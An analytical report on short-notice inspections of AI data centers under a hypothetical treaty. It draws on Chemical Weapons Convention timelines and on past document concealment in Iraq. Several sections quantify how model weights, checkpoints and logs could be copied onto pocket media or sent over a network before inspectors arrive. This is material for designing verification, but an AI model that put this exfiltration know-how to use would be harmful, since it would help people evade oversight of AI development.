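# Small storage media and the screening of staff leaving an inspected AI facility

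## What happens at the gate when inspectors arrive at short notice?

A treaty that limits AI development would need a way to check data centers, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run AI models. Arms control already has the challenge inspection for cases where trust has broken down. This is a short-notice inspection of a site where another state suspects a treaty violation.

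Suppose inspectors have reached a suspected AI site. They are standing at the exits of the perimeter, the agreed line around the site, but the host (the inspected state together with the company that operates the site) has not yet let them in. When a shift ends, technicians, guards and cleaners walk out to the car park. Any of them could be carrying the prohibited model, because a trained model is a set of files that can fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. No AI treaty with inspections exists, so it is an open question what the inspectors may do about this. The closest precedent comes from chemical weapons inspections.

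### The timetable for chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. It is the usual template because it has many member states rather than two, covers private firms with trade secrets to guard, and has a detailed procedure for challenge inspections. Part X of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out that procedure almost hour by hour.

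A state that suspects another of a violation sends an inspection request to the OPCW's Director-General, giving the site's location, the grounds for its concern and, if it can draw one, the perimeter it wants. The Director-General picks a team that includes no national of either state. He must tell the inspected state which site is at issue at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry, such as an airport. The later deadlines run from that arrival. With the minimum notice, they convert as follows.

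| Step | Deadline under Part X | Hours after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state learns which site | At least 12 hours before the team arrives | 0 |
| Team reaches the point of entry | – | 12 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 hours after arrival | 24 |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival | 36 |
| Team is at the perimeter and takes over exit monitoring | 36 hours after arrival | 48 |
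| Host gives access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after arrival | 120 |

These are the latest permissible times, and a host with nothing to hide may prefer to move faster. If the team needs more than 12 hours to travel, every time below the first row moves later by the extra travel time. The 108 hours are probably the sum of 36 hours to bring the team to the site and up to 72 hours of argument there about where the perimeter should run. After that, the host's perimeter, which should enclose the whole of the requested perimeter, becomes final.

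For the first 24 hours after notice, nobody has to watch the exits. For the next 24, the host must monitor them. Traffic logs or video recordings are enough, though the host may let members of the inspection team do the monitoring instead. The inspectors don't have to be there in person until hour 48. Even then, they have the right to inspect vehicles, but not staff who leave on foot or staff members' private cars. At a site that works 12-hour shifts, four shifts would go home before the inspectors reach the perimeter, and ten before the host must let them through it.

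This is less lax for chemistry than it sounds, because reactors and storage tanks are heavy and chemical residues cling to pipes and soil. Under the annex, the team may take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent from the moment it reaches the perimeter, so a host that spends two days cleaning up still risks detection. A file leaves no such residue outside the building. The computers' own records may show who copied what, but they are inside, and the host has had custody of them for five days.

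The time limits are shorter at sites that a state has already declared under the convention. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival in the country, and for most declared facilities the briefing and discussion before access may take no more than three hours. With the minimum notice, inspectors get inside within 39 hours of the notification instead of 120. An AI treaty that required states to declare their large data centers and set similarly different limits for declared and undeclared sites would therefore considerably reduce the problem at the gate for declared sites. The longer limits would still apply to undeclared sites, which would presumably attract the worst suspicions.

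The CWC's rules for managed access are another part of the template that fits AI badly. Under these rules, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors see, so that the inspectors can answer their question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The protective measures that the annex allows include shrouding computer systems and logging them off. Computers are mostly irrelevant to the inspection of a chemical plant, but they are what inspectors would come to a data center to examine, so an AI treaty would have to rewrite that list.

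### What might be in the pocket

Four kinds of data matter here, and they are useful to an inspector in different ways.

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer starts with billions of more or less random numbers, and thousands of specialised chips adjust them over weeks or months until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on suitable hardware anywhere, without repeating the training. The weights also let inspectors test what the model can do.

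A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a training run. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that a hardware failure does not force them to restart the run from the beginning. Besides the weights, a checkpoint often contains the data needed to resume training, such as running averages used to calculate the next adjustment to each weight and a record of how much of the training data has been used. A series of checkpoints shows how the model changed during the run, which can help to show that the model was trained the way its developer claims.

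*Training logs* record what the developer ran, when, on which chips and data, and with what results. If a treaty caps the amount of computing that may go into one model, inspectors can't tell from the weights alone whether someone broke the cap, but they might be able to tell from the logs if those are genuine.

A *hash commitment* relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint (64 characters in one widely used version). Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint or, for a file as large and unpredictable as a set of weights, to work back from the fingerprint to the contents. A developer could therefore lodge the fingerprints of its checkpoints and logs with a treaty body as it goes along, without revealing anything about the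 model. An inspector could later ask for one of those files, recompute its fingerprint and check whether it matches the one lodged.

Inspectors can compare the files at the site with their registered fingerprints. If the host has removed a registered file from the site, it cannot produce it, and the inspectors know exactly what is missing. If the host offers a doctored version, the fingerprints differ. But a copy has the same fingerprint as the original, so a match does not show whether another copy left in someone's bag. The method also cannot detect the removal of a file that the developer never registered, and a developer who trains a prohibited model has every reason not to register it.

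### Who goes home

Most of the staff at a data center do not build AI models. Technicians replace failed drives, chips and cables in the data hall, where the servers are kept. Electricians and cooling engineers keep the power and cooling systems running. Guards and cleaners, often employed by outside firms, come and go on their own shifts. Delivery drivers, repair contractors and suppliers' engineers who fly in to fix network faults visit irregularly. The researchers who design the training runs usually connect from an office elsewhere and may never pass through the gate.

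One person may have physical access to a facility's drives while another has access to the files. A technician may handle a drive without being able to read it, if the operator encrypts its storage. A researcher may be able to read everything but be in another city. Anyone who wanted to carry a usable copy out through the gate would need both kinds of access, or an accomplice with the kind they lack. The operator could easily arrange this, and a challenge inspection has to allow for an operator who is complicit in the violation.

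A large data center usually has between several dozen and a few hundred permanent staff, which is few for a building of that size. The figure is rough because it depends on how much work the operator contracts out, and construction on the same campus can add thousands of workers. Suppose 100 people leave a site at the end of each 12-hour shift. On the CWC's slow timetable, there would be 400 departures before inspectors reached the perimeter and another 600 before they got inside. Checking 100 people twice a day is manageable, and airports handle far more, but no procedure at the gate can make up for the first 400 departures, which happen before inspectors arrive.

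### Where agreements on AI stand

Governments have not yet agreed to anything close to inspections, and the United States and China have got no further than talks. On September 24, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Two days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) briefly reported the Chinese version.

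The American version was not much longer. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet left open what would count as an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An inspectorate with a right to stand at the gates of American data centers would be a clear example of what he warned against.

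The results of November's diplomacy are less clear. Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on the 19th. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions a session of the new dialogue. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, still listed the next round for November. The formal round may therefore have been postponed or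 held with little publicity. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

An understanding on human control of military decisions would be a strange place to start with inspections, since it concerns how officers use a system, not what is on a server. The subjects Bessent had named for the dialogue on November 10 are better suited to inspections. They included how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A shared rule on such assessments would eventually raise the question of how each side knows which models the other has.

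### What the proposals expect of inspectors

Researchers have gone further than governments, though on-site inspection tends to be secondary in their designs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks: checking that a state's declared uses of AI chips comply, and checking that it has no undeclared uses. They propose six layers of verification, none of which is a search at the exit. Three rely on equipment, which includes security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the ordinary work of intelligence agencies.

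A second outline came out of a research event in April 2026. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and finds that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. For AI, it proposes a new body modelled on the OPCW. This body would rely first on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong, when a state asked, or on routine visits to the largest sites. The paper also proposes that certain anomalies in computing should trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Formal challenge inspections have gone unused when the suspect has a great power behind it, so an inspection that depends on a state making the accusation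 may never happen.

The automatic trigger would probably make matters worse at the gate, though it is a sensible answer to that problem. A host that knows the threshold would also know when it had crossed it. It could then expect inspectors well before any formal notice, so its actual warning would be longer than the 12 hours in the CWC. Keeping the threshold secret would help somewhat, but states may not agree to a trigger without knowing what sets it off.

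In their RAND proposal, Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the equipment-based layers until there is substantial further research, whereas interviews and whistleblower programs need relatively little preparation. An early AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on what staff are willing to tell inspectors. Exit screening would treat those same technicians and contractors as possible couriers, and a person whose bag has just been emptied on a table in front of her employer may be less inclined to talk.

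## How much of a prohibited AI project fits in a pocket?

The value of searching a technician's bag depends partly on what could be in it. The largest open-weight models of 2026 (those whose weights anyone can download) fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, as do the code and most of the logs behind a model. Training data and full sets of checkpoints fit on a small bag of drives, so very little in an AI project would need a vehicle to move it.

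### Weights

Weights consist of parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts. The size of the file follows from how many there are:

*file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

The developer chooses the second factor. During training, each number usually takes up two or four bytes. For everyday use, developers often round it to one byte or four bits (half a byte), because a smaller model needs fewer chips and the rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly. A model with one trillion parameters therefore takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each, 1 TB at one byte and 0.5 TB at four bits. The French company Mistral put the weights of a model this size online in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

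Published file sizes stay close to the formula:

| Model | Parameters | Bits each | Formula | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.40 TB | 1.56 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 16 | 4.80 TB | 4.89 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 8 | 2.40 TB | 2.50 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4 | 1.20 TB | 1.45–1.59 TB |
| K2-Horizon | 379 billion | 16 | 0.76 TB | 0.76 TB |

The size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from its file list on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 come from *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, vLLM's guide to running the model, and are converted from tebibytes, which are 10% larger than terabytes. The last row shows the biggest of six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

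The four-bit files are 11% to 33% larger than the formula implies because four-bit formats also store a shared scaling factor for each small block of numbers, and developers usually leave some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. One eight-bit factor for every 32 numbers raises the average to 4.25 bits per number, which would bring Kimi K3 to 1.49 TB. A trillion parameters at "four bits" therefore more realistically take up 0.55 to 0.65 TB than 0.5 TB. A four-bit file isn't necessarily an inferior copy. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with the rounding in place from the fine-tuning stage onward and released the four-bit version as the full model.

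Kimi K3 is at the top of the open-weight range. According to baeke.info (2026), which summarises an analysis of Hugging Face data, the largest Chinese open model in each month of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, and in almost every month it was larger than any open model from an American lab.

A treaty would probably be most concerned with the strongest models, though, and their developers mostly keep the weights and parameter counts secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count by testing how many obscure facts it knows. The method is rough. For four versions of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 line, all with a published count of one trillion, its estimates run from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. But a rough count is enough here, because even a model with ten trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3, would take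 up about 6 TB at four bits and fit on one or two pocket drives.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint that can resume training is several times larger than the weights alone. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on protecting training runs against hardware failures, counts 14 bytes per parameter for a common setup:

- 2 bytes for the rounded parameter that the chips calculate with;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of it, because many adjustments are too small to register in the rounded one;
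- 4 bytes for a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, the signals that show which way to adjust it;
- 4 bytes for a running average of the squares of those gradients, which helps to set how large the next adjustment should be.

For one trillion parameters, that makes 14 TB. The record of the run's progress adds almost nothing to this.

Other setups give somewhat different totals. The training software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also keeps the precise copy and the two running averages at four bytes per number. A checkpoint with only these three would take up 12 bytes per parameter, and software could recreate the rounded copy from the precise one. Muon, a newer method for calculating the adjustments, keeps one running average instead of the usual two, which brings the total down to 10 bytes under the accounting in *Training Foundation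 Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025). At the upper end, the storage benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons uses a 15 TB checkpoint for a one-trillion-parameter model, of which 13.2 TB is data other than the weights. A range of 10 to 15 TB per trillion parameters covers all of these.

Developers who save both training checkpoints and weights see the same gap in size. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the checkpoint for resuming training is 923 GB, while the weights for running the same model are about 225 GB. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the 2022 open model BLOOM, listed the model's full checkpoint at 2.3 TB and its weights at 329 GB.

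The model can be run or trained further without the extra data. People who fine-tune an open-weight model start from the weights and let the running averages build up again, which makes the start of training less smooth. So the 14 TB is not much of an obstacle to continuing a prohibited project elsewhere. The extra data may be more useful to an inspector. *FlashNext-RL* reports that resuming from a saved checkpoint reproduced the next step of the original run. If that holds for the run in question, an inspector with the full checkpoint could repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the developer's records.

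A single training run produces many checkpoints. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have to save one every 1.5 minutes to keep the losses from hardware failures small. At 15 TB per checkpoint, that is more than 14,000 TB a day. Developers overwrite nearly all of them within hours or days and keep a selection. The K2 Team published 68 checkpoints of its largest model. If each is as large as the final weights, they total about 52 TB.

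### Logs, code, results and data

*K2-Horizon* is a useful guide to the rest of a project because its developers released nearly everything. Besides the models, they released the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 TB of training data. They did not give sizes for the logs and code, so those sizes have to be estimated.

Training logs are mostly small. BigScience's *tr11d-760M-logs* contains the main text log of one run of a small model, at 313 MB, and 58 logs of that size would total 18 GB. The individual metric files in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs*, from a run of a model with 104 billion parameters, are no larger than a few megabytes. Runs on big clusters log more, particularly if the operator keeps readings from every chip. If it stores ten readings per chip every minute, such as power draw and temperature, at eight bytes each, 100,000 chips would produce about 1 TB over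 90 days, before compression. These readings would be especially useful for checking a cap on computing, and they would take up about as much space as the model itself.

Code takes up little space. A million lines of 40 characters take up 40 MB, and a full history of changes might bring that to a gigabyte. Evaluation results range from a page of scores to complete transcripts. If a model works through 10,000 long tasks and writes a million tokens (word fragments of about four characters) on each, the transcripts take up 40 GB.

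Training data takes up the most space. The K2 Team's 21.6 TB is nearly all text, code and mathematics, and it doesn't include the data for the later training stages, which users can regenerate with the released code. Images and video need much more space.

### Cards, sticks and pocket drives

The largest ordinary memory cards on sale in 2026 hold 2 TB, in both the SD size used in cameras and the fingernail-sized microSD. Tom's Hardware lists SanDisk's 2 TB microSD card at $570. *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!* (Digital Camera World, 2026) explains that the format of existing cards is limited to 2 TB. Larger cards work only in devices built for a newer standard. SanDisk announced an 8 TB SD card and a 4 TB microSD card in August 2024 and planned to sell them in 2025, but at the Computex trade fair in mid-2026 Notebookcheck still could not get a price or release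 date from the company. These cards would let someone carry two to four times as much data in the same pocket.

Larger media still fit in a trouser pocket. CFexpress Type B cards, which professional video cameras use, measure about 38 by 30 millimetres and hold up to 4 TB. Many portable solid-state drives (SSDs) also hold at most 4 TB, but some hold 8 TB. Digital Camera World's *SanDisk announces its fastest-ever portable SSD (and boy is it fast!)* lists one SanDisk model at 3.35 by 2 by 0.39 inches and its 4 TB version at $920. USB sticks hold up to 2 TB.

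With these capacities, the parts of a project sort themselves as follows. A "drive" here is a 4 TB portable SSD.

| Part of the project | Approximate size | What would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Under 1 GB | One card |
| Training logs without chip readings | 20 GB | One card |
| Evaluation transcripts | 40 GB | One card |
| Weights, one trillion parameters, 4 or 8 bits | 0.5–1 TB | One card |
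| Chip readings, 100,000 chips for 90 days | 1 TB | One card |
| Weights of Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | One card |
| Resumable checkpoint, one trillion parameters | 10–15 TB | Three or four drives |
| Training data of K2-Horizon | 21.6 TB | Six drives |
| 68 checkpoints of the largest K2-Horizon model | 52 TB | 13 drives |
| Every checkpoint from one day on 100,000 chips | 14,000 TB | 3,500 drives |

Even the bag of 13 drives is small. Each drive has a volume of about 43 cubic centimetres, so together they take up little more than half a litre. Everything in the table except the last row comes to roughly 90 TB, which would fit on 24 drives that take up about a litre and cost around $22,000. Server drives are denser still. StorageReview tested one that holds 61.44 TB, nearly three times the size of the K2 Team's released training data.

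Only the data in the last row would require a vehicle, and the 3,500 drives holding it would fit in the boot of a car. Hardly any developer would keep that data. The right to inspect departing vehicles, which chemical weapons inspectors have, would therefore cover little that staff could not carry out just as easily on foot.

### How long copying takes

Copying time is the file size divided by the write speed of the card or drive. At 100 megabytes per second (MB/s), 1 TB takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

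Makers often advertise peak speeds, which a device may hold for only a few seconds. For a file this large, the sustained speed matters, and memory cards carry ratings for it. V30 means that the card will sustain a write speed of at least 30 MB/s, according to TechSpot, and V90 means at least 90 MB/s. The usual connection for SD cards has a maximum speed of 104 MB/s, according to AnandTech's *Western Digital Previews 4 TB SD Card*. SanDisk's Extreme PRO cards reach up to 140 MB/s using the company's own technology, according to Dong Knows Tech's *Western Digital Unveils 200MB/s SanDisk Extreme PRO SD and microSD Cards*, but 100 MB/s is a reasonable upper figure for an ordinary card in an ordinary reader.

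| Medium | Largest on sale | Sustained write speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD or microSD card, V30 | 2 TB | At least 30 MB/s | 9.3 hours |
| SD card, V90 | 2 TB | At least 90 MB/s | 3.1 hours |
| USB stick | 2 TB | 100 MB/s (assumption; models vary widely) | 2.8 hours |
| Portable SSD | 8 TB | 500 MB/s (assumption) | 33 minutes |
| CFexpress Type B card | 4 TB | At least 1,600 MB/s | 10 minutes |

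The 2 TB V90 card costs $1,999, according to RedShark News (2026), which also reports that wholesale prices for memory chips have more than tripled since September 2025, mostly because AI data centers are buying so many. For the CFexpress card, the table uses the certified minimum speed for continuous video recording from the maker's announcement, Sandisk (2026), which also advertises peaks of 3,500 MB/s. The two assumptions are needed because makers of sticks and portable SSDs rarely promise a sustained speed.

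The data center's own storage would not slow down the copying. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* describes benchmark results in which one system read back a checkpoint for a 1.25-trillion-parameter model in 29 seconds.

Under the chemical weapons timetable, 24 hours can pass between notice of an inspection and the first required record of what leaves the site. That is long enough to write 2.6 TB at a V30 card's minimum speed of 30 MB/s, which is more than the card can hold. The weights of Kimi K3 would take about 14 hours to copy at that speed, a little over four hours at 100 MB/s, and 16 minutes on the CFexpress card. Larger items can take longer than 24 hours. A 14 TB checkpoint would take 39 hours at 100 MB/s and eight hours at 500 MB/s, and the 52 TB series of checkpoints would take 29 hours at 500 MB/s. These times assume that the host fills one drive at a time, and filling several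 at once would shorten them proportionally.

A stricter AI treaty could require exit records to begin sooner, say four hours after notice. This would somewhat constrain a host with tens of terabytes to move and only slow equipment. It would do nothing about the weights, since no inspection team can reach a foreign site within 16 minutes, or about copies the host made before notice.

### Hard drives on a flight to Malaysia

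In 2025, a Chinese AI developer had a large amount of training data carried abroad by hand. The case concerned export controls, and no inspectors were involved. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so some Chinese companies take their data to chips in other countries. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The engineers' employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data, and they flew because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

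Some retellings got the amount of data wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reported 80 TB for each of the 60 drives, which would total 4,800 TB. In the original article, 80 TB is the total for all the drives, or about 1.3 TB per drive. Only the original figure is plausible, because the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 TB.

The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters. This was less than a hundredth of the data they had brought, and would have fit on a single 1 TB card. The account seems to come mainly from people involved in the trips. A week later, Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune.

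If the figures are right, a luggage inspector would have had 60 hard drives to find on the way into the data center, but possibly just one card on the way out.

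## What would a host gain by having someone carry a drive out?

A host might want data gone from an inspected site for three reasons, and an exit search can hinder only two of them.

*Relocating a model* means sending out the weights, perhaps with a checkpoint, so that the host can run the prohibited model or train it further somewhere the inspectors aren't looking. This saves the host from repeating the training. One copy is enough, and the original can stay where it is. The host needs chips at the new site, but not many if it only wants to run the model. One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has 2.3 TB of memory, which is more than the weights of Kimi K3 take up.

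*Hiding records* means moving logs, evaluation results or old checkpoints out of the inspectors' reach while keeping them for the host's own use. The host would want to keep logs that could reveal a violation because engineers can also use them to see which settings worked and which wasted time. Hiding records is harder than relocating a model because the host has to find and wipe every copy on its servers and in its backups, or inspectors could still find the records.

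*Destroying records* doesn't require anyone to leave. If the operator encrypts its drives, it can make them unreadable in seconds by erasing the keys.

An exit search can stop a host from hiding its logs elsewhere, but not from destroying them. A host that can't get its logs out has to either leave them where inspectors might read them or destroy them. A host that deletes the only copy of a frontier model loses the result of a whole training run, but it loses very little by deleting the chip readings from a finished run, so a search at the gate would rarely save those readings for the inspectors.

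### Who is behind it

When the courier works for the host, as the engineers who flew hard drives to Malaysia worked for their employer, the operator supplies the encryption keys and the host's guards knowingly let the drive through. The host also chooses when the drive leaves, which will usually be before any inspector has reached the perimeter.

An employee who steals the weights to sell them has none of the help that the host's own courier would get. The operator wants to catch him as much as the inspectors do, and it may well run its own searches during an inspection, when strangers are on site and normal routines are disrupted. Inspectors could get some screening by letting the host protect itself, though guards who stop thieves won't necessarily stop the host's courier.

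An employee who takes a card out to give it to the inspectors is an awkward case, because nobody at the gate can tell her card from a thief's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims about AI. A search by the host's guards could catch this employee and give the host both the evidence and her name.

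A staff member who wants to show the inspectors a file would be safer giving them its name, or its 64-character fingerprint on a slip of paper, than carrying out a copy on a drive. The inspectors would then know what to ask the host for, but the host could still delete the file if it found out in time.

### Why not delete the files or send them over the network?

Much of the argument that searching bags is pointless is true. The argument is that a host with something to hide doesn't need a courier, because it can delete the files, send them over the network, or keep a copy elsewhere from the start.

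A host that deletes its only copy of a model deprives the inspectors of evidence, but it also loses the model. If the treaty is meant to keep certain models out of use, that is a partial success, though the engineers still know how to train another.

Whether the network makes a courier unnecessary depends on its speed. The table shows how long it would take to send the weights of Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) and how much a host could send in 48 hours. Under the chemical weapons timetable, that much time can pass between notice and the inspectors' arrival at the perimeter.

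| Speed of the outside link | Time to send 1.56 TB | Data sent in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes | 2,160 TB |
| 10 gigabits per second | 21 minutes | 216 TB |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.5 hours | 22 TB |
| 100 megabits per second | 35 hours | 2.2 TB |
| 10 megabits per second | 14 days | 0.2 TB |

Large data centers usually have links at the fast end of this range, so a courier would be a strange choice while the network is running normally. Long distances and borders can slow transfers. The company that flew 80 TB to Malaysia did so because sending the data over the internet could have taken months, which implies a usable speed of around 100 megabits per second.

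A search at the gate starts to matter when the facility's network connection has been cut or limited to about the speed in the last row. Scher and Thiergart discuss such limits for another purpose, to stop a group of chips from taking part in a training run spread over several sites. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a slow link to the outside, which can carry the model's text output but not the updates that chips exchange during training. At four bytes per token, a link of 10 megabits per second can carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, but it would take two weeks to send the weights.

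At a site with tight limits on outgoing network traffic, carrying a memory card out in a pocket would be by far the fastest way to remove data. A full 2 TB card that reaches the car park in ten minutes moves data at about 27 gigabits per second, not counting the time it takes to fill the card. The network limit would have to cover every cable and wireless link, because a host could use any link that the inspectors had missed.

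The hardest part of the objection to answer is that a copy may already be elsewhere. Developers keep backups at other sites in case of fire, and a host that planned to break a treaty would probably make one long before inspectors asked to visit. A search during the inspection could then catch only what the site had produced since the last copy left. If training is still under way, that might include the latest checkpoint, which could be valuable to the host.

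Screening is more effective if it and the network limit have both been in place since before training began, because they then also cover earlier opportunities to take copies out. It is therefore most useful as a permanent arrangement at declared sites, and least useful as an emergency measure at the undeclared sites that would attract the most suspicion, where nobody has limited the network and the host may have had months to make copies.

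### Paper records in Iraq

The best evidence of how a host behaves when inspectors look for records comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. Their formal right to see sites, records and vehicles went much further than the CWC's rules do, but Iraqi officials spent years keeping documents away from them.

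Iraq both moved and destroyed documents. In *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998), UNSCOM's chairman described a 1993 document from a factory that had made missile launchers. The factory undertook to clear its premises of official papers that concerned UNSCOM's work by moving documents to "alternative sites" and destroying "soiled" ones, except those of its commercial section. Iraq also told UNSCOM that between April 1991 and February 1993 it had hidden documents, destroyed duplicates and put documents on microfiche, the compact storage of the time.

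Many of the hidden papers came to light because Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Less than two weeks later, an Iraqi official suggested that the head of UNSCOM stop at a chicken farm on his way to the airfield. The boxes there held over a million pages, as well as photographs and computer disks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit*. Scanned at 100 kilobytes per page, a million pages would take up 100 GB, a twentieth of the capacity of the largest memory card now on sale.

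#### The car park, September 1991

The size of Iraq's nuclear equipment helped inspectors in 1991. In Frontline's *What It Took*, David Kay, who led IAEA teams that year, described a June inspection of a military base. Experts who had studied aerial photographs had told his team that the base had no rear exit. Four of his inspectors climbed a water tower there, and about 90 seconds into their video, dust rose at the back of the base, where huge transporters were driving off with machines for enriching uranium.

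In September, Kay's team made a surprise search for documents in a building in central Baghdad, after a defector reported that Iraq was gathering its nuclear records in one place. The team found an order from two weeks earlier to clear the building of sensitive documents because Kay was coming. The building's head of security had written at the bottom, "I can't do it in this time frame," but he could have removed the same records in an afternoon if they had been on a few drives.

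In Iraq, the inspectors were the ones trying to carry documents out, and the host controlled the exit. Iraqi officials took back some of the documents, according to a United Nations chronology, but the inspectors refused to give up a second set. Iraq held the team of 43 in the car park for four days before letting it leave with the papers. The papers showed that Iraq had been designing a nuclear weapon, though it had previously admitted to no more than enriching uranium.

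#### Briefcases and smoke, 1997

In April 1997 an inspector saw a man slip down a back stairwell with a folder at a research facility in Baghdad, a UN official told The Christian Science Monitor. The man said the folder held personal papers for his wife. A linguist on the team looked at the papers on the spot, and the first was about producing a biological weapons agent. The linguist could not have read the files on an encrypted memory card.

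A better-known incident followed in September, when Diane Seaman, an American microbiologist, was leading an unannounced inspection. She skipped the usual tea with the director, ran into two men with briefcases, chased them and took the briefcases. Two second-hand accounts, both given to Frontline, differ on where she met the men. Scott Ritter, another UNSCOM inspector, said it was on the back stairs, and the journalist Barton Gellman said it was at the back door.

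The Herald's *Does Saddam have hidden weapons of mass destruction* identifies the building as Iraq's Food and Drug Examination Laboratory. In its version, Seaman found the men in an upstairs office on September 25, 1996. The year is almost certainly wrong, because in Ritter's account Butler approved the follow-up to Seaman's discovery, and Butler did not become UNSCOM's chairman until July 1997.

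According to Ritter, the papers had the letterhead of the Special Security Organization, one of Saddam Hussein's security services, and concerned "biological activity" and gas gangrene. The Herald writes that they described a project to turn gas gangrene into a battlefield weapon. This may be too strong, because the bacterium that causes gas gangrene is also a common cause of food poisoning, and a food laboratory would have an innocent reason to test for it. UNSCOM treated the papers as a lead and sent a convoy to the organization's offices at night, but armed guards stopped it on the way. Neither Ritter nor Gellman mentions the papers leading to any weapon.

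Earlier the same month, Iraqi officials had gotten rid of documents without carrying them past anyone. On September 17 UNSCOM arrived at a site in central Baghdad. Iraq declared the site "sensitive", which under the agreed rules required it to freeze all movement inside. The team waited 50 minutes for a senior official. During the wait, according to a report by the United Nations (1997), it filmed people moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a river. When the inspectors got in, they found nothing relevant, the UN official told The Christian Science Monitor. UNSCOM could not establish what the burned papers had said. Erasing files in a data center would not produce smoke that inspectors could film.

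#### A physicist's house, January 2003

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002. On January 16, 2003, UN inspectors made their first unannounced visits to private homes and found a box of documents in the house of a physicist, Faleh Hassan. The papers were mostly about lasers, including their use in enriching uranium. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, pointed out in UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) that Baghdad had said it had no more papers to turn over. Blix put the number of pages at about 3,000, while the IAEA and the American government put it at about 2,000.

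Hassan told The Independent that Iraq had cancelled its research on laser enrichment in 1988 and that he had never worked on it. But a slide that the White House (2003) published with Colin Powell's February speech to the Security Council called the find "dramatic confirmation" of intelligence reports. It also credited intelligence with leading the inspectors to the house.

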